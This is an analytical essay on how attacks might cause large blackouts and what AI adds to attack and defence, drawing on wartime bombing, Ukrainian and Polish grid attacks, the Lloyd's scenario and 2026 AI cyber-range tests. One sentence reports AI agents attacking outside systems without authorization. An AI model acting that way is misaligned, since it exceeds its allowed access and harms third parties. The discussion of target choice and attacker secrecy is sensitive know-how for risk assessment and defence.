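Allied planners in the Second World War thought they had found a hub in the German economy. Most military machines needed ball bearings, and factories around the town of Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's supply.

*Strategic Bombing Surveys*, a reprint of the US government's postwar study, reports that 200 US bombers attacked Schweinfurt on August 17, 1943, and 36 did not return. Bearing production there in September was 35% of its earlier level. On October 14, the United States sent 228 bombers and lost 62, with another 138 damaged. At that loss rate, a crew would have had about a one in five chance of surviving five missions. The air force did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months.

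Germany used that time to spread production over more sites, and repairs were easier than they looked because the machines were damaged much less than the buildings. Manufacturers drew on stocks and redesigned equipment to use other kinds of bearings. By the autumn of 1944, output was back to its earlier level despite further raids. *Strategic Bombing Surveys* reports no evidence that the attacks had "any measurable effect on essential war production".

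The economist Mancur Olson explained this in 1962, and Mark Harrison summarizes the argument in a column for VoxEU. Planners had tried to identify essential goods when they should have looked for essential uses. Many German machines had ball bearings where plain bearings would do, so after the raids the remaining ball bearings could go to the machines that needed them. Olson criticized targeting methods that assumed a fixed need for each input. The same assumption produces the most alarming results in the simulation of Hungarian companies.

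Albert Speer, who ran German war production, later said that continued attacks on the ball-bearing industry would have brought arms production to a standstill within months. Nobody can test that claim, but the campaign against synthetic oil shows how much effort continued attacks took. The largest plant was partly working again about ten days after the first attack, so the Allies had to keep attacking it. In 22 attacks over about a year, they dropped more than 18,000 tons of bombs on it, compared with about 12,000 tons on the ball-bearing industry. The plant's output averaged 9% of capacity. Germany had as many as 350,000 people repairing and rebuilding its oil plants, but total synthetic oil production still fell from 316,000 tons a month to 17,000 by September 1944.

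Oil was also harder to replace, since the synthetic plants were already a substitute for imports and Germany had few unimportant uses of oil left to cut. Transport may have been another good target. Harrison (2020), in *Economic Warfare in Twentieth-Century History and Strategy*, concludes that bombing German production had small effects at best, but that bombing transport may have had far-reaching effects once the scale was large enough.

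Harrison also describes a belief that closely resembles the modern fear of cascades. Before the First World War, influential writers expected a break in trade to spread through complex economies until they collapsed. Those economies proved much more adaptable than the writers expected. A country at peace might adapt more slowly than wartime Germany, whose officials could requisition workers and materials, but it could import what it lacked.

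### Attacks on the Ukrainian and Polish grids

Ukraine's grid has suffered both covert cyberattacks and open bombardment, with very different effects. In December 2015, a cyberattack cut off about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. A year later, another blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. Investigators linked both to Russia. If each customer in 2015 was a household of 2.5 people and all of them lost power for the full six hours, the outage totaled about 3.4 million person-hours. Sixteen-hour power cuts for a million people total 16 million person-hours a day, nearly five times as much.

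Power cuts that long are now common in Ukraine. Russia began a sustained missile and drone campaign against the country's grid in October 2022. On November 23, it fired about 70 missiles, of which Ukraine said it shot down 51. Ukraine's operating nuclear plants disconnected, and most of the country and about half of Moldova lost power. A day later, the grid operator could meet about half of Ukraine's demand. By that count, about 20 missiles got through and started a cascade that crossed a border, although earlier strikes had weakened the grid.

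The lasting damage came from repeated strikes. In June 2024, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Russia had destroyed 9 GW of generating capacity, half the previous winter's peak demand of 18 GW. Ukraine has since repaired some plants, imported electricity from the European Union and added new generation. But Bondarenko (2026) reports that the new generation is not enough for this winter, and that a former head of the grid operator considers the program a failure.

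Ukraine's grid was in poor condition again in November 2026. Russia attacked energy facilities more than 20 times on November 3 alone, according to the Ukrainian site h.ua (2026). Kyiv had long power and water cuts, nuclear plants had to reduce output because the network was damaged, and further strikes and air-raid alerts slowed repairs. On November 25, LB.ua (2026) reported outages of up to 16 hours a day in some regions. Zelensky said that month that Ukraine was generating more electricity than it used but still had very large shortages, according to the state news agency Ukrinform (2026). Presumably the damaged network could not carry the power to where people needed it.

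Russia's campaign against Ukraine's grid is far larger than a bounded attack. Russia has used many thousands of missiles and drones over four years, and can launch more as soon as crews finish a repair. Even so, it has not shut down the whole grid for more than a short time. An attacker without a large arsenal would find it much harder to keep a country of that size without power.

The most serious recent cyberattack on a grid elsewhere in Europe hit about 30 wind and solar farms in Poland on December 29, 2025, along with a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The attackers damaged equipment at the farms and cut their communications with grid operators, but the farms kept producing electricity and customers kept their heat. Poland's national cyber response team concluded that even losing all 30 farms would not have destabilized the grid at the time. Having many small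 power sources helped, since the attackers had to get into dozens of sites to threaten a modest share of supply. But they did get into dozens, which suggests that similar sites can share weaknesses.

### The nine-substation finding

In March 2014, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on a leaked analysis by the US energy regulator FERC, which found that losing nine substations at once on a very hot day could black out most of the United States. The country had about 55,000 substations, according to Knake's *A Cyberattack on the U.S. Power Grid*, so nine was about one in 6,000. The nine had to be in different parts of the country, which has several synchronous areas.

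FERC's acting head condemned the leak. Officials and people in the industry said the finding might exaggerate the danger, since grids have spare paths and an attacker would struggle to disable so many sites at once. FERC never published the full analysis, so outsiders cannot check how it modeled the spare paths or what it assumed about operators' responses. But the idea that a few well-chosen losses can cause a large blackout is consistent with the simulation by Hines and colleagues and with what happened in Ukraine in November 2022.

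Smaller attacks in the United States have had much smaller effects. In 2013, attackers damaged 17 transformers at a California substation. The utility rerouted power and avoided a major blackout, but repairs took 27 days. In December 2022, attacks on two substations in North Carolina cut off about 45,000 customers, some for four days. Neither case tests the loss of nine critical sites at once. After the leak, regulators required grid owners to identify their most critical substations and plan how to protect them.

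The finding was about starting a blackout, not recovering from one. If the rest of the grid was intact, operators could probably restore much of the power supply within days by working around the nine sites. Some regions might then have to ration power for months while waiting for large transformers.

### The Lloyd's scenario

Lloyd's *Business Blackout* (2015), written with the University of Cambridge, describes a fictional cyberattack that damages 50 generators in the northeastern United States. The resulting cascade leaves 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, DC, without power. Power returns to half of the area within three days, but some places wait up to two weeks, partly because engineers keep undamaged generators off until they understand what happened to the others. Deliberate attack has an advantage here, because accidents seldom create so much doubt about whether equipment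 is safe to use.

The report estimates that the United States would lose $243 billion of GDP over five years. The loss rises to $1,024 billion in the most extreme version, in which 100 generators are damaged and restoring 90% of supply takes four weeks. Direct losses of business revenue are much smaller, at $61 billion and $223 billion. The highest of these figures is about a tenth of the $10 trillion threshold.

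The report predicts a rise in deaths but doesn't give a number. The average outage is equivalent to the whole region losing power for 3.8 days in the main version and 13.8 days in the extreme one. If deaths rose by 28%, as they did in New York during the 2003 blackout, from a normal rate of 9 per 1,000 people a year, there would be about 2,400 excess deaths in the main version and 8,900 in the extreme one.

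Lloyd's considered the scenario improbable but possible. *Quantifying Improbability* (Lee, Moskowitz and Pinelis, 2018), a study from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, estimated its probability by simulating attacks on 244 power plants in the region. An attack succeeded if it disabled about 18,000 MW, roughly a tenth of the region's generating capacity, by damaging no more than 50 generators.

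If every intrusion worked, an attacker who chose plants at random succeeded 6.8% of the time, while one who started with the largest plants always succeeded. With no limit on the number of generators, the random attacker needed 28 plants on average and the selective one nine, a ratio of about 3. This is close to the 3.6 from the power-flow model, although the two ratios measure different things.

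Real intrusions often fail, and the results depend heavily on the failure rate. The table assumes that the attacker tries the largest plants first and can damage at most 50 generators.

| Share of plants the attacker can compromise | Chance of success | Chance if the 20 largest plants are fully protected |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05% | Almost zero |
| 10% | 7% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 59.5% | 7.3% |
| 40% | 98.5% | 54.7% |
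| 100% | 100% | Almost 100% |

Lee and colleagues think 10% best matches the Lloyd's scenario. When they removed the limit of 50 generators, the chance of success rose even more sharply between 10% and 20%, from 17% to 99%. A rough calculation explains this. The target generators had a total capacity of about 202,000 MW, and the simulation assumed that five out of seven attacks on generators at compromised plants would work. An attacker who compromised 10% of plants would therefore disable about 14,000 MW on average, which is too little, while one who compromised 20% would disable about 29,000 MW, which is more than enough.

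These figures are encouraging for defenders, because a modest improvement in security could turn an attack that would probably succeed into one that probably wouldn't. Protecting 20 of the 244 plants makes a large difference unless the attacker is very capable. Defenders can use the same information about hubs as attackers, and they usually have better maps.

The estimates could be wrong in either direction. The simulation ignores the risk that the attackers will be discovered while they prepare, so it overstates their chance of success. But it also treats each intrusion as independent. If every control room had the same equipment with the same flaw, a single method might work almost everywhere, and the success rate could approach 100%. Nobody has measured the true rate, so the study is a more reliable guide to which factors affect the probability than to its actual value.

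An attacker could also disconnect generators instead of damaging them, which Lee and colleagues point out would be easier. The result would look more like the 2003 blackout, which cost about $7 billion and ended for most customers within 48 hours.

### Speed, intensity and control

The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues that covert cyberattacks have generally done less harm than people feared because attackers have to trade off speed (how soon an operation takes effect), intensity (how much harm it does) and control (how far the result matches their plan). *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) quotes his conclusion that improving one tends to worsen the other two.

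The trade-off exists because covert attackers work inside systems they don't own. They have to learn how each system behaves without being noticed, which takes time. Hurrying makes them more likely to make mistakes or get caught. Doing more harm usually means reaching more systems, which gives defenders more chances to notice and makes the effects harder to predict.

Russian operations in Ukraine fit this pattern. The attackers spent many months preparing for the 2015 blackout, which lasted hours. The 2016 attack was more ambitious, and later analysis suggested it was also meant to damage equipment, but power was back in about an hour. NotPetya did far more harm in 2017 by spreading automatically, but its makers could not contain it, and it hit companies in Russia too. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its cyberattacks had limited effects and Ukraine recovered quickly, according to Bahrami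 and colleagues. Russia could launch more missiles the next day because missiles did not depend on hidden access that defenders could remove.

Maschmeyer's evidence comes from a small number of operations by one country, and the public knows little about capabilities that governments have never used. Slow preparation is also less of a constraint if an attacker does it years in advance. In 2024, US agencies said that Chinese state hackers had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years. Such an attacker could act quickly in a crisis if the access still worked. Bahrami and colleagues expect AI to weaken the trade-off by automating work that now limits human teams. Several of them work for companies that sell AI security products and so have a commercial interest in the question, but their argument should still be tested.

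For now, few groups seem able to carry out a large covert attack on a grid. Knake judged in 2017 that such an attack would take a team with varied skills months or years of work, and that states were the main threat. In 2016, US utilities reported three cyber incidents to the Department of Energy, none of which affected customers, while weather caused 41 outages that affected 5.2 million.

### Starting a blackout and sustaining one

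Choosing targets well is most useful for starting a cascade. An attacker needs only one moment when the grid can't withstand the attack, and can prepare for it, while defenders have to be ready every day. Once the grid is down, its operators know they are under attack and other regions can send help.

Suppose crews in a region can repair five substations a week. If an attacker disables 20 in one night, all of them will be working again after four weeks. To keep 20 out of service for a year, the attacker has to disable another five every week, or about 280 in total, 14 times as many as in the first attack. The later attacks are also likely to be harder, as owners add guards, change their software or move equipment, and the attacker will have used up the best targets at the start.

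A careful attacker could instead target equipment that takes a long time to replace, such as large transformers, so that a single attack might cause shortages for months or years. But the parts that carry the most power are not always the slowest to replace, and spares or temporary routes may cover the loss. The attacker would have to find enough parts that are both heavily used and slow to replace, and destroy them before anyone responded. This kind of attack is the most worrying for a single country because the choice of target would affect how long the outage lasts as well as its size.

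Even with generous assumptions, an outage would have to last for years to cause a global catastrophe. Multiplying the number of people affected by the 2003 North American blackout by 3.6 gives roughly 190 million, which is fewer than the roughly 240 million the Eastern Interconnection serves. This probably overstates the effect of targeting, because that blackout was already an unusually bad accident. If an outage of this size doubled the death rate, as in the high estimate for Iraq in 1991, it would have to last nearly six years to kill 10 million people.

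## Judging what AI adds to attack and to defence

AI could let more people attempt attacks on infrastructure, make each attempt more likely to work, or raise the maximum damage that one attack can do. Only a higher maximum would make a global catastrophe more likely. Suppose ten groups a year each have a 1% chance of causing a $1 billion blackout, for an expected loss of $100 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 100 and the chance of success to 10%, the expected loss rises to $10 billion a year, but the worst blackout any one group could cause would still cost $1 billion.

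Better odds of success can also let a group manage a larger attack on many sites at once. In the Johns Hopkins simulation of attacks on power plants, doubling the share of plants that attackers could compromise turned a probable failure into a probable success. AI could therefore help a group succeed at a much larger attack that would otherwise have failed. But a blackout would still stop at the edge of the synchronous area, a limit of the grid that AI wouldn't change.

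*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates what AI adds to the expected annual damage from nine kinds of cyberattack, including one that disrupts infrastructure. It multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt. In these estimates, the AI systems of 2025 increased the expected damage for seven of the nine. No single factor explained most of the increase, and AI did not consistently help either novices or experts more.

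The estimates are weak evidence about infrastructure. Nine human experts judged only one kind of attack, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. For the other eight kinds, the researchers used a language model playing five different experts, and one person checked its answers for implausible values. For ransomware, the language model's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower than the human experts' estimates. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. AI has also improved a great deal since the estimates were made, and their risk model gives a significantly higher risk for systems that can do every task in the two benchmarks they used. But the risk model calculates an expected loss, which is a poor guide to the maximum loss.

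### What a $100 billion attack on the grid would take

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a paper from the AI policy research institute GovAI, examines an AI-enabled attack that causes $100 billion of economic damage. It estimates that this would take a blackout of around 100 million people for roughly a week, four orders of magnitude more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid so far. A rough check supports that comparison. The blackout would total 16.8 billion person-hours, about 5,000 times as much as the 2015 cyberattack in Ukraine, which came to at most about 3.4 million. The true ratio is probably higher, because some Ukrainian customers got their power back early.

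The required size of a blackout depends on its cost per person per day. GovAI's figures imply about $140. In the main version of the 2015 scenario from Lloyd's, businesses lose about $170 of revenue per person per day of outage, but the country loses almost $700 of GDP, counted over five years. At the GDP rate, a blackout affecting 100 million people would cost $100 billion in a day and a half. The 2003 blackout in North America fits GovAI's rate better, as it cost about $7 billion, or $140 for each of some 50 million people, most of whom had power back in less than two days.

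An attack that did $100 billion of damage would be a national disaster, but that is only a hundredth of the $10 trillion that clearly counts as a global catastrophe. A week without power for 100 million people would cause roughly 5,000 to 17,000 excess deaths, going by the death rates in New York in 2003 and Iraq in 1991.

GovAI considered two ways an attacker could cause such a blackout: physically damaging critical equipment, or starting a cascade and then stopping operators from recovering. It found no single narrow technical obstacle in either case that AI might remove. The main obstacle seems to be operational, because the attacker has to coordinate many different skills across dozens to hundreds of targets.

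Suppose an attack has five steps, all of which must succeed, and each has a 50% chance. The whole attack then works about 3% of the time. An AI system that makes one step certain to succeed only doubles this to 6%, while a system that raises every step to 90% makes the attack work 59% of the time. An AI system that is excellent only at breaking into computers would therefore help an attacker much less than one that is reasonably good at every step.

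GovAI concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards specific to it. An AI system that could enable people with little skill to carry out such an attack would probably also pose more serious risks in other domains, so developers should already have reason to restrict it. This is a convincing argument about priorities, but it is less reassuring about the grid, because a safeguard that blocks help with biological weapons, for example, may do nothing to block help with a cyberattack.

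The most capable states may already be able to carry out a $100 billion attack, but GovAI thinks the prospect of retaliation or escalation deters them outside active conflict. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, similarly warns in Axios' *The Big One* that the United States would not necessarily limit its response to cyberspace. It is therefore unclear how making the attack easier for these states would affect the risk. Small groups may worry less about retaliation, according to *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), so the most worrying development would be an AI system that gave a small group the operational capacity of a state.

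Attacks that cause $10 billion of damage look easier to GovAI, and may provide a better threshold for deciding when a model needs extra safeguards. If an outage costs $140 per person per day, $10 billion is the cost of 10 million people losing power for a week, or 100 million for about 17 hours. An accidental blackout in 2003 did nearly this much damage, so the grid can fail on that scale. Ten billion dollars is ten times the dollar threshold in the California and New York laws, but far below the "hundreds of billions" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

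### How AI performs at each stage

To cause a long, widespread blackout, an attacker has to find the right targets, get into their networks, understand the equipment, disable many sites, and keep them out of service. The evidence of AI's progress is strongest for getting into networks. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models' ability to do this on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to break into.

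In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that TokenFeed's *An AI just passed every cyberattack test Britain could design* describes as a 32-stage intrusion that takes a human expert about 20 hours. The model failed the AI Security Institute's industrial range, Cooling Tower. The institute cautioned that this did not necessarily show weakness with industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part. In May, a newer version of the model completed Cooling Tower in about 3 of 10 attempts, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*.

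| Range | What it simulates | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended company network | Newer version of Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | Newer version of Claude Mythos Preview | About 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | Company network with stronger security | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 attempts |

The Zero Energy results are from November. Unlike the earlier company range, Zero Energy had no planted way in, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months building the range, and that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in after a median of 15.4 hours and at a median cost of $168. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every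 completed run, at a median cost of $429, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen before on its ranges.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Zero Energy represents a company's network, and breaking into a utility's office network does not by itself give an attacker control of its equipment. But many intrusions into industrial systems must first pass through ordinary computers, so progress on company networks removes one of the obstacles.

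AI also helps attackers understand equipment. An industrial security expert quoted in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) says attackers used to need the device itself or long study of technical manuals. AI reduces that work, though experts told Sabin that it isn't fundamentally changing how hackers break in.

The security company Frenos tested whether AI models could plan attacks on industrial systems, such as the software that monitors water treatment. According to *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026), Frenos gave ten models information about possible targets and asked them to work out the steps toward a set goal. Three models produced a successful plan in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in 18% to 32% of attempts, and the best foreign open-weight model, which anyone can download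 and run, succeeded in 36%.

Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't tell whether the low scores came from lack of ability, refusals or something else. Frenos also has a commercial interest in the danger appearing serious. More importantly, a plan that works on paper may fail on a live system with undocumented changes, worn equipment and staff who notice odd behavior. But Frenos gave the models fairly simple tools, and better ones might have raised the scores.

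Finding targets is probably a smaller obstacle, at least for a state. AI can search public documents quickly, but the best targets depend on how power flows through the grid on a particular day, and much of the data needed to find them is not public. Even with complete data, an outsider might not be able to predict what a given attack would do. Spain's grid passed its operators' own security checks on the morning of the 2025 blackout.

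### Coordinating attacks on many sites

Coordination, the main limit GovAI identifies, is partly a shortage of skilled people. If preparing an attack on one site takes a specialist a month, 200 sites take 200 specialist-months, and few groups have enough specialists for that. AI agents could do much of this work in parallel. At the median cost of the Zero Energy runs, 200 intrusions would cost about $34,000. Real intrusions would cost more, but the cost of running the models is unlikely to stop any serious attacker.

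In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude agents to try to steal information from about 30 organizations, with AI doing 80% to 90% of the tactical work and people making a few important decisions. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded. The group did not have to act on all its targets at once, or keep its access to all of them until it could.

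Secrecy is a harder problem for the attacker than labor. If defenders have a 2% chance of discovering the attacker at each site, and the chances are independent, an attacker at 50 sites has about a 36% chance of staying hidden at all of them. At 200 sites, the chance falls to under 2%. One discovery may warn everyone, because defenders can share what they find. For a two-in-three chance of staying hidden at all 200 sites, the attacker would have to reduce the risk at each site to 0.2%.

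AI could affect that risk in either direction. Agents can work slowly and may be able to survey a network without setting off alerts. But defenders can use AI to look for intruders, and many copies of one model may make the same telltale mistakes. None of the UK tests measured this, because nobody was monitoring the simulated networks. Agents have probably already loosened the limit on labor, but their effect on the limit set by the need for secrecy is largely unknown. This is the biggest gap in the evidence on how far AI has raised the practical maximum. Filling it would require a test against many defended industrial sites at once.

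AI helps attackers least with keeping the sites down. Software can repeat an attack with very little effort, but after the first blackout operators know they have an intruder and can disconnect systems or run equipment by hand. If the attack physically breaks equipment, the outage lasts as long as crews need to repair or replace it, and AI does not lengthen that time. AI might help attackers break more parts, which matters more if spares are scarce.

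Stronger claims are common. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns of automated attacks that could hit thousands of systems at once and trigger failures across connected infrastructure. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that individuals could cause disruption that once only governments could. This is plausible for a local outage and may soon be for a regional one. The Center for AI Safety's *AI is assisting cyberattacks* suggests that AI able to attack infrastructure without human help could threaten harm comparable to that of nuclear weapons. The roughly 5,000 to 17,000 deaths in GovAI's week-long blackout scenario are far fewer than a nuclear war would cause, so the comparison would hold only if outages lasted many months or covered several continents.

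An AI agent could also cause damage that nobody intended. Nakasone told Axios that a state that had broken into systems critical to food or water might accidentally cause an outage if it lost control of an agent. Agents have already attacked outside systems without authorization, including an attack by OpenAI agents on the AI company Hugging Face this year. The threat of retaliation does little to prevent accidents, although it might make a state more careful about which tools it uses.

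### Attacks on utilities in 2026

The most important recent attacks hit water systems in the United States and a power plant in Britain. Hackers attacked water plants in 12 US states, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy*. In some towns the attacks affected water pressure, and officials told people to boil their water as a precaution.

US officials have established that hackers used AI in at least part of this campaign. They warned in August that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a type of device that had played a key role in the attacks. That does not show how much difference AI made, since a skilled person might have written a similar script and suspected Iranian hackers had studied US infrastructure for years.

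The *Telegraph* reported that Iran-backed hackers broke into a power plant in Britain and prompted a four-day shutdown. The attack did not affect the country's wider power supply. Nobody has publicly established that the hackers used AI in the attack, and the type of plant and the affected devices are still unknown. An opinion piece in the Free Beacon calls the intrusion relatively unsophisticated. One industrial security expert told Sabin with medium confidence that the same group was behind both sets of attacks.

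So far these attacks are evidence of more attempts, and perhaps a better chance of success, but not of greater maximum harm. The US campaign reached 12 states, so one group may be able to hit many places that use the same kind of device. The harm stayed small partly because most water systems serve a single town. A failed water system does not shift its load onto others, as a failed power line does.

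The number of attacks will probably grow. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other organizations warned that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread in the coming months, according to Rankiteo's *An AI cyberattack could turn off America's lights*. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, make this hard to prevent because their developers can't monitor or cut off people who misuse them, as they can with closed models. The AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, a gap that was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

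### Depending on AI to run the grid

AI may also make infrastructure more fragile by becoming part of it. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, warns that utilities are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks. It compares this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyberattacks that they still struggle to stop. The paper also predicts that AI will replace some workers, leaving fewer chances for a person to step in during a failure.

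Many current uses of AI in infrastructure are fairly safe. For example, grid operators use AI to predict demand so that they can schedule enough generation, as CSIS's *AI for the Grid* explains. If the forecast is 50,000 MW and customers use 52,000, operators can call on reserves. An AI system that directly controls equipment is more dangerous, because a bad output can take effect before anyone checks it. In *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, warn of models that become less accurate as a plant changes and of AI that bypasses safety procedures. The US Department of Energy has built a test platform that lets utilities measure, before they use a model, how easily someone could manipulate it.

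People who run equipment by hand make it harder for an attacker's software to cause physical effects, and they help with recovery. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that replacing them with AI could make attacks easier and repairs slower. Ukrainian crews restored power manually after the 2015 cyberattack. A utility could not do this if it no longer employed enough people who knew how.

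AI can also bring scattered equipment under common control. Stockton notes that energy companies are using it to pool and control the power from many small solar systems and batteries. The number of devices makes it harder to disable them individually, but an attacker who got into a company's control system might not need to.

Data centers create a different risk because they are very large loads that can disappear suddenly. In July 2024, a transmission line fault in northern Virginia caused voltage dips, and data centers using about 1,500 MW switched to their own backup power almost simultaneously, according to the reliability body NERC. Voltage and frequency on the grid rose, and operators had to bring the voltage down. The grid survived, but a sudden loss of load can add to excess voltage, which caused the Iberian blackout. The 1,500 MW was over four times the generation that went offline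 with the Granada transformer at the start of the Iberian cascade, although the two are not directly comparable because losing load raises frequency and losing generation lowers it.

The risk grows as data centers get larger. A large grid can manage a fault that disconnects ten sites of 150 MW each, but losing ten sites of 1,000 MW each would remove 10,000 MW of demand, roughly the output of ten nuclear reactors. Grid operators can reduce this risk by requiring data centers to stay connected through brief voltage dips. A senior US energy official told McDonnell (2026), in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*, that expanding the grid to supply AI also gives attackers more equipment to target. AI may also help with planning. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports that the Texas grid operator and MIT are working on machine learning to improve planning for new connections.

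Grid operators increasingly depend on AI, which itself depends on electricity and communications. A utility that relies on an AI service to plan its restart after a blackout would lose that service if the data center running it ran out of backup fuel. Keeping a local copy and practicing without AI would avoid this problem, but both cost money even in years without a blackout.

### Fixing flaws before attackers use them

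The same abilities help defenders find flaws, and defenders can find them before attackers do if developers give them early access to new models. A US executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a channel for this. According to S&P Global (2026), it lets operators of critical infrastructure work with the government and AI developers to fix flaws before attackers exploit them. The order also directed agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools. In July, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that uses models such as Anthropic's Mythos to find flaws and tell defenders which to fix first.

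Small utilities probably have the most to gain from using AI for defence, since few can afford a team of security experts. The UK's AI Security Institute and National Cyber Security Centre say AI can scan systems for flaws and wrong settings, test which ones an attacker could use, and help investigate intrusions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. The institute also recommends ordinary measures such as regular updates and strict control over who can log in.

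The cost of running AI models no longer looks like the main problem in defending utilities. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the think tank CNAS, raises the concern that powerful AI costs too much to run for defenders to cover every system, while an attacker can pick just one. The United States has roughly 3,000 electric utilities and 50,000 community water systems. Testing each of them once, at $168 a run, would cost about $9 million, and testing each 100 times would cost about $900 million. These are rough figures based on one simulated network. The federal government could afford either amount, though repairing what the tests found would cost much more.

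Some software comes with a mathematical proof, checked by a computer, that it lacks certain flaws. A proof covers every input within its stated limits, while testing covers only the inputs that someone tries. Such proofs are rare because they take a lot of expert work. Proving one small operating-system kernel correct took a research team several years. AI that writes proofs could greatly reduce this work, and nobody would have to trust the AI, because a separate program checks each step. The proofs cover only the properties that someone specified, and do not protect against a stolen password or a badly configured device. An old controller also gains no protection until its owner installs new software.

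Industrial equipment is slow to patch because it often has to run continuously, and an update that causes a fault might stop a water plant. Scanning can also be risky, since some industrial systems react badly to unexpected traffic. Owners therefore test updates carefully and may wait for a planned shutdown to install them. Many also lack the staff to do this quickly. US regulators have had trouble getting owners to move faster. The Environmental Protection Agency tried to make water utilities adopt basic cybersecurity measures, then withdrew the policy after legal challenges from states and industry groups.

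This makes the lead that defenders get from early access much less valuable for old equipment. Suppose a new model finds a flaw, and an open model that can also find it becomes available six months later. An office that updates its computers every month will have fixed the flaw by then. A plant that shuts down for maintenance once a year has about an even chance of fixing it in time, and a plant whose manufacturer no longer issues updates has no chance. In the last case, publishing the flaw might help attackers more than defenders.

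Owners can still protect equipment they cannot patch by disconnecting it from the internet, limiting which computers can send it commands, and keeping enough trained staff to run it by hand. These measures are much older than AI, and they work against flaws that nobody has found yet.

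## Testing whether several systems could fail together worldwide

After the 2025 blackout, Spain restarted its grid with power from France and Morocco, and after Hurricane Maria, Puerto Rico got fuel and food from the US mainland. Most of the evidence on recovery and deaths comes from events like these, where places that still had power could help. If grids, phone networks and fuel supplies failed together in many countries, they would have little help to offer each other, and outages could last far longer.

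Systems can fail together because one brings down the next, or because the same thing hits them all. Theorists have focused mostly on the first, but the second is probably more likely to cause a worldwide failure.

### Two networks that need each other

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, worked out the mathematics of the two-network model that Valdez and colleagues describe. In that model, a node fails if its partner in the other network fails or if it is cut off from the largest connected cluster in its own network. Suppose both networks have the same number of nodes, connected at random, with an average of k links per node. A random loss in the first network leaves a fraction p of its nodes working, and failures then pass back and forth between the networks until no more nodes fail.

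Let P be the share of nodes still working at the end. A node has no link to the surviving cluster with probability e^(−kP), and it needs at least one such link in each network. The equations therefore reduce to

P = p · (1 − e^(−kP))²

For a single network, the same reasoning gives P = p · (1 − e^(−kP)), without the square. The square makes the collapse sudden. When the cluster is small, halving its size halves a node's chance of having a link to it in one network and quarters the chance of having one in both. A small cluster therefore keeps shrinking until nothing is left, so the cascade ends with either a large cluster or none.

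If each node has four links on average, for example, losing 35% of nodes at random leaves 46% of nodes working, but losing 40% leaves none. After the 40% loss, the share still working falls from 60% to 53%, 43%, 39%, 36% and 34% as the failure passes back and forth. The decline then slows to about 1.4 percentage points a round before speeding up again.

| Average links per node | Random loss that destroys a single network | Random loss that destroys a coupled pair | Share of the pair still working just before collapse |
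|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 60% | 2% | 50% |
| 3 | 67% | 18% | 42% |
| 4 | 75% | 39% | 31% |
| 10 | 90% | 75% | 13% |

A single network with hubs usually survives random failures well. In the model, however, a coupled pair of such networks is easier to destroy than a pair with more evenly spread links, because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other.

Some nodes, such as a communications server with emergency power, can work without a partner. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) reviews versions of the model that include such nodes. When 80% of nodes depended on a partner, the collapse was still abrupt, but when only 10% did, the network shrank gradually, much as a single network does.

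Havlin and colleagues also run the model on a map of Italy, with each communications server connected to the nearest power station. When one power station fails, four servers lose power. Three more stop because they lose their connection to the main communications cluster. Power stations that depend on those servers then shut down and cut off others, until more than half of the system is down.

They connect this example with Italy's 2003 blackout, but the example is a simulation. The real blackout began when a tree touched a power line and other lines overloaded. Lost communications may have made it worse, as Valdez and colleagues report, although two of those researchers also helped create the model. The simulation can't settle whether lost communications contributed, because it would produce a cascade on that map whatever had happened in 2003.

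### Adding realistic power flows

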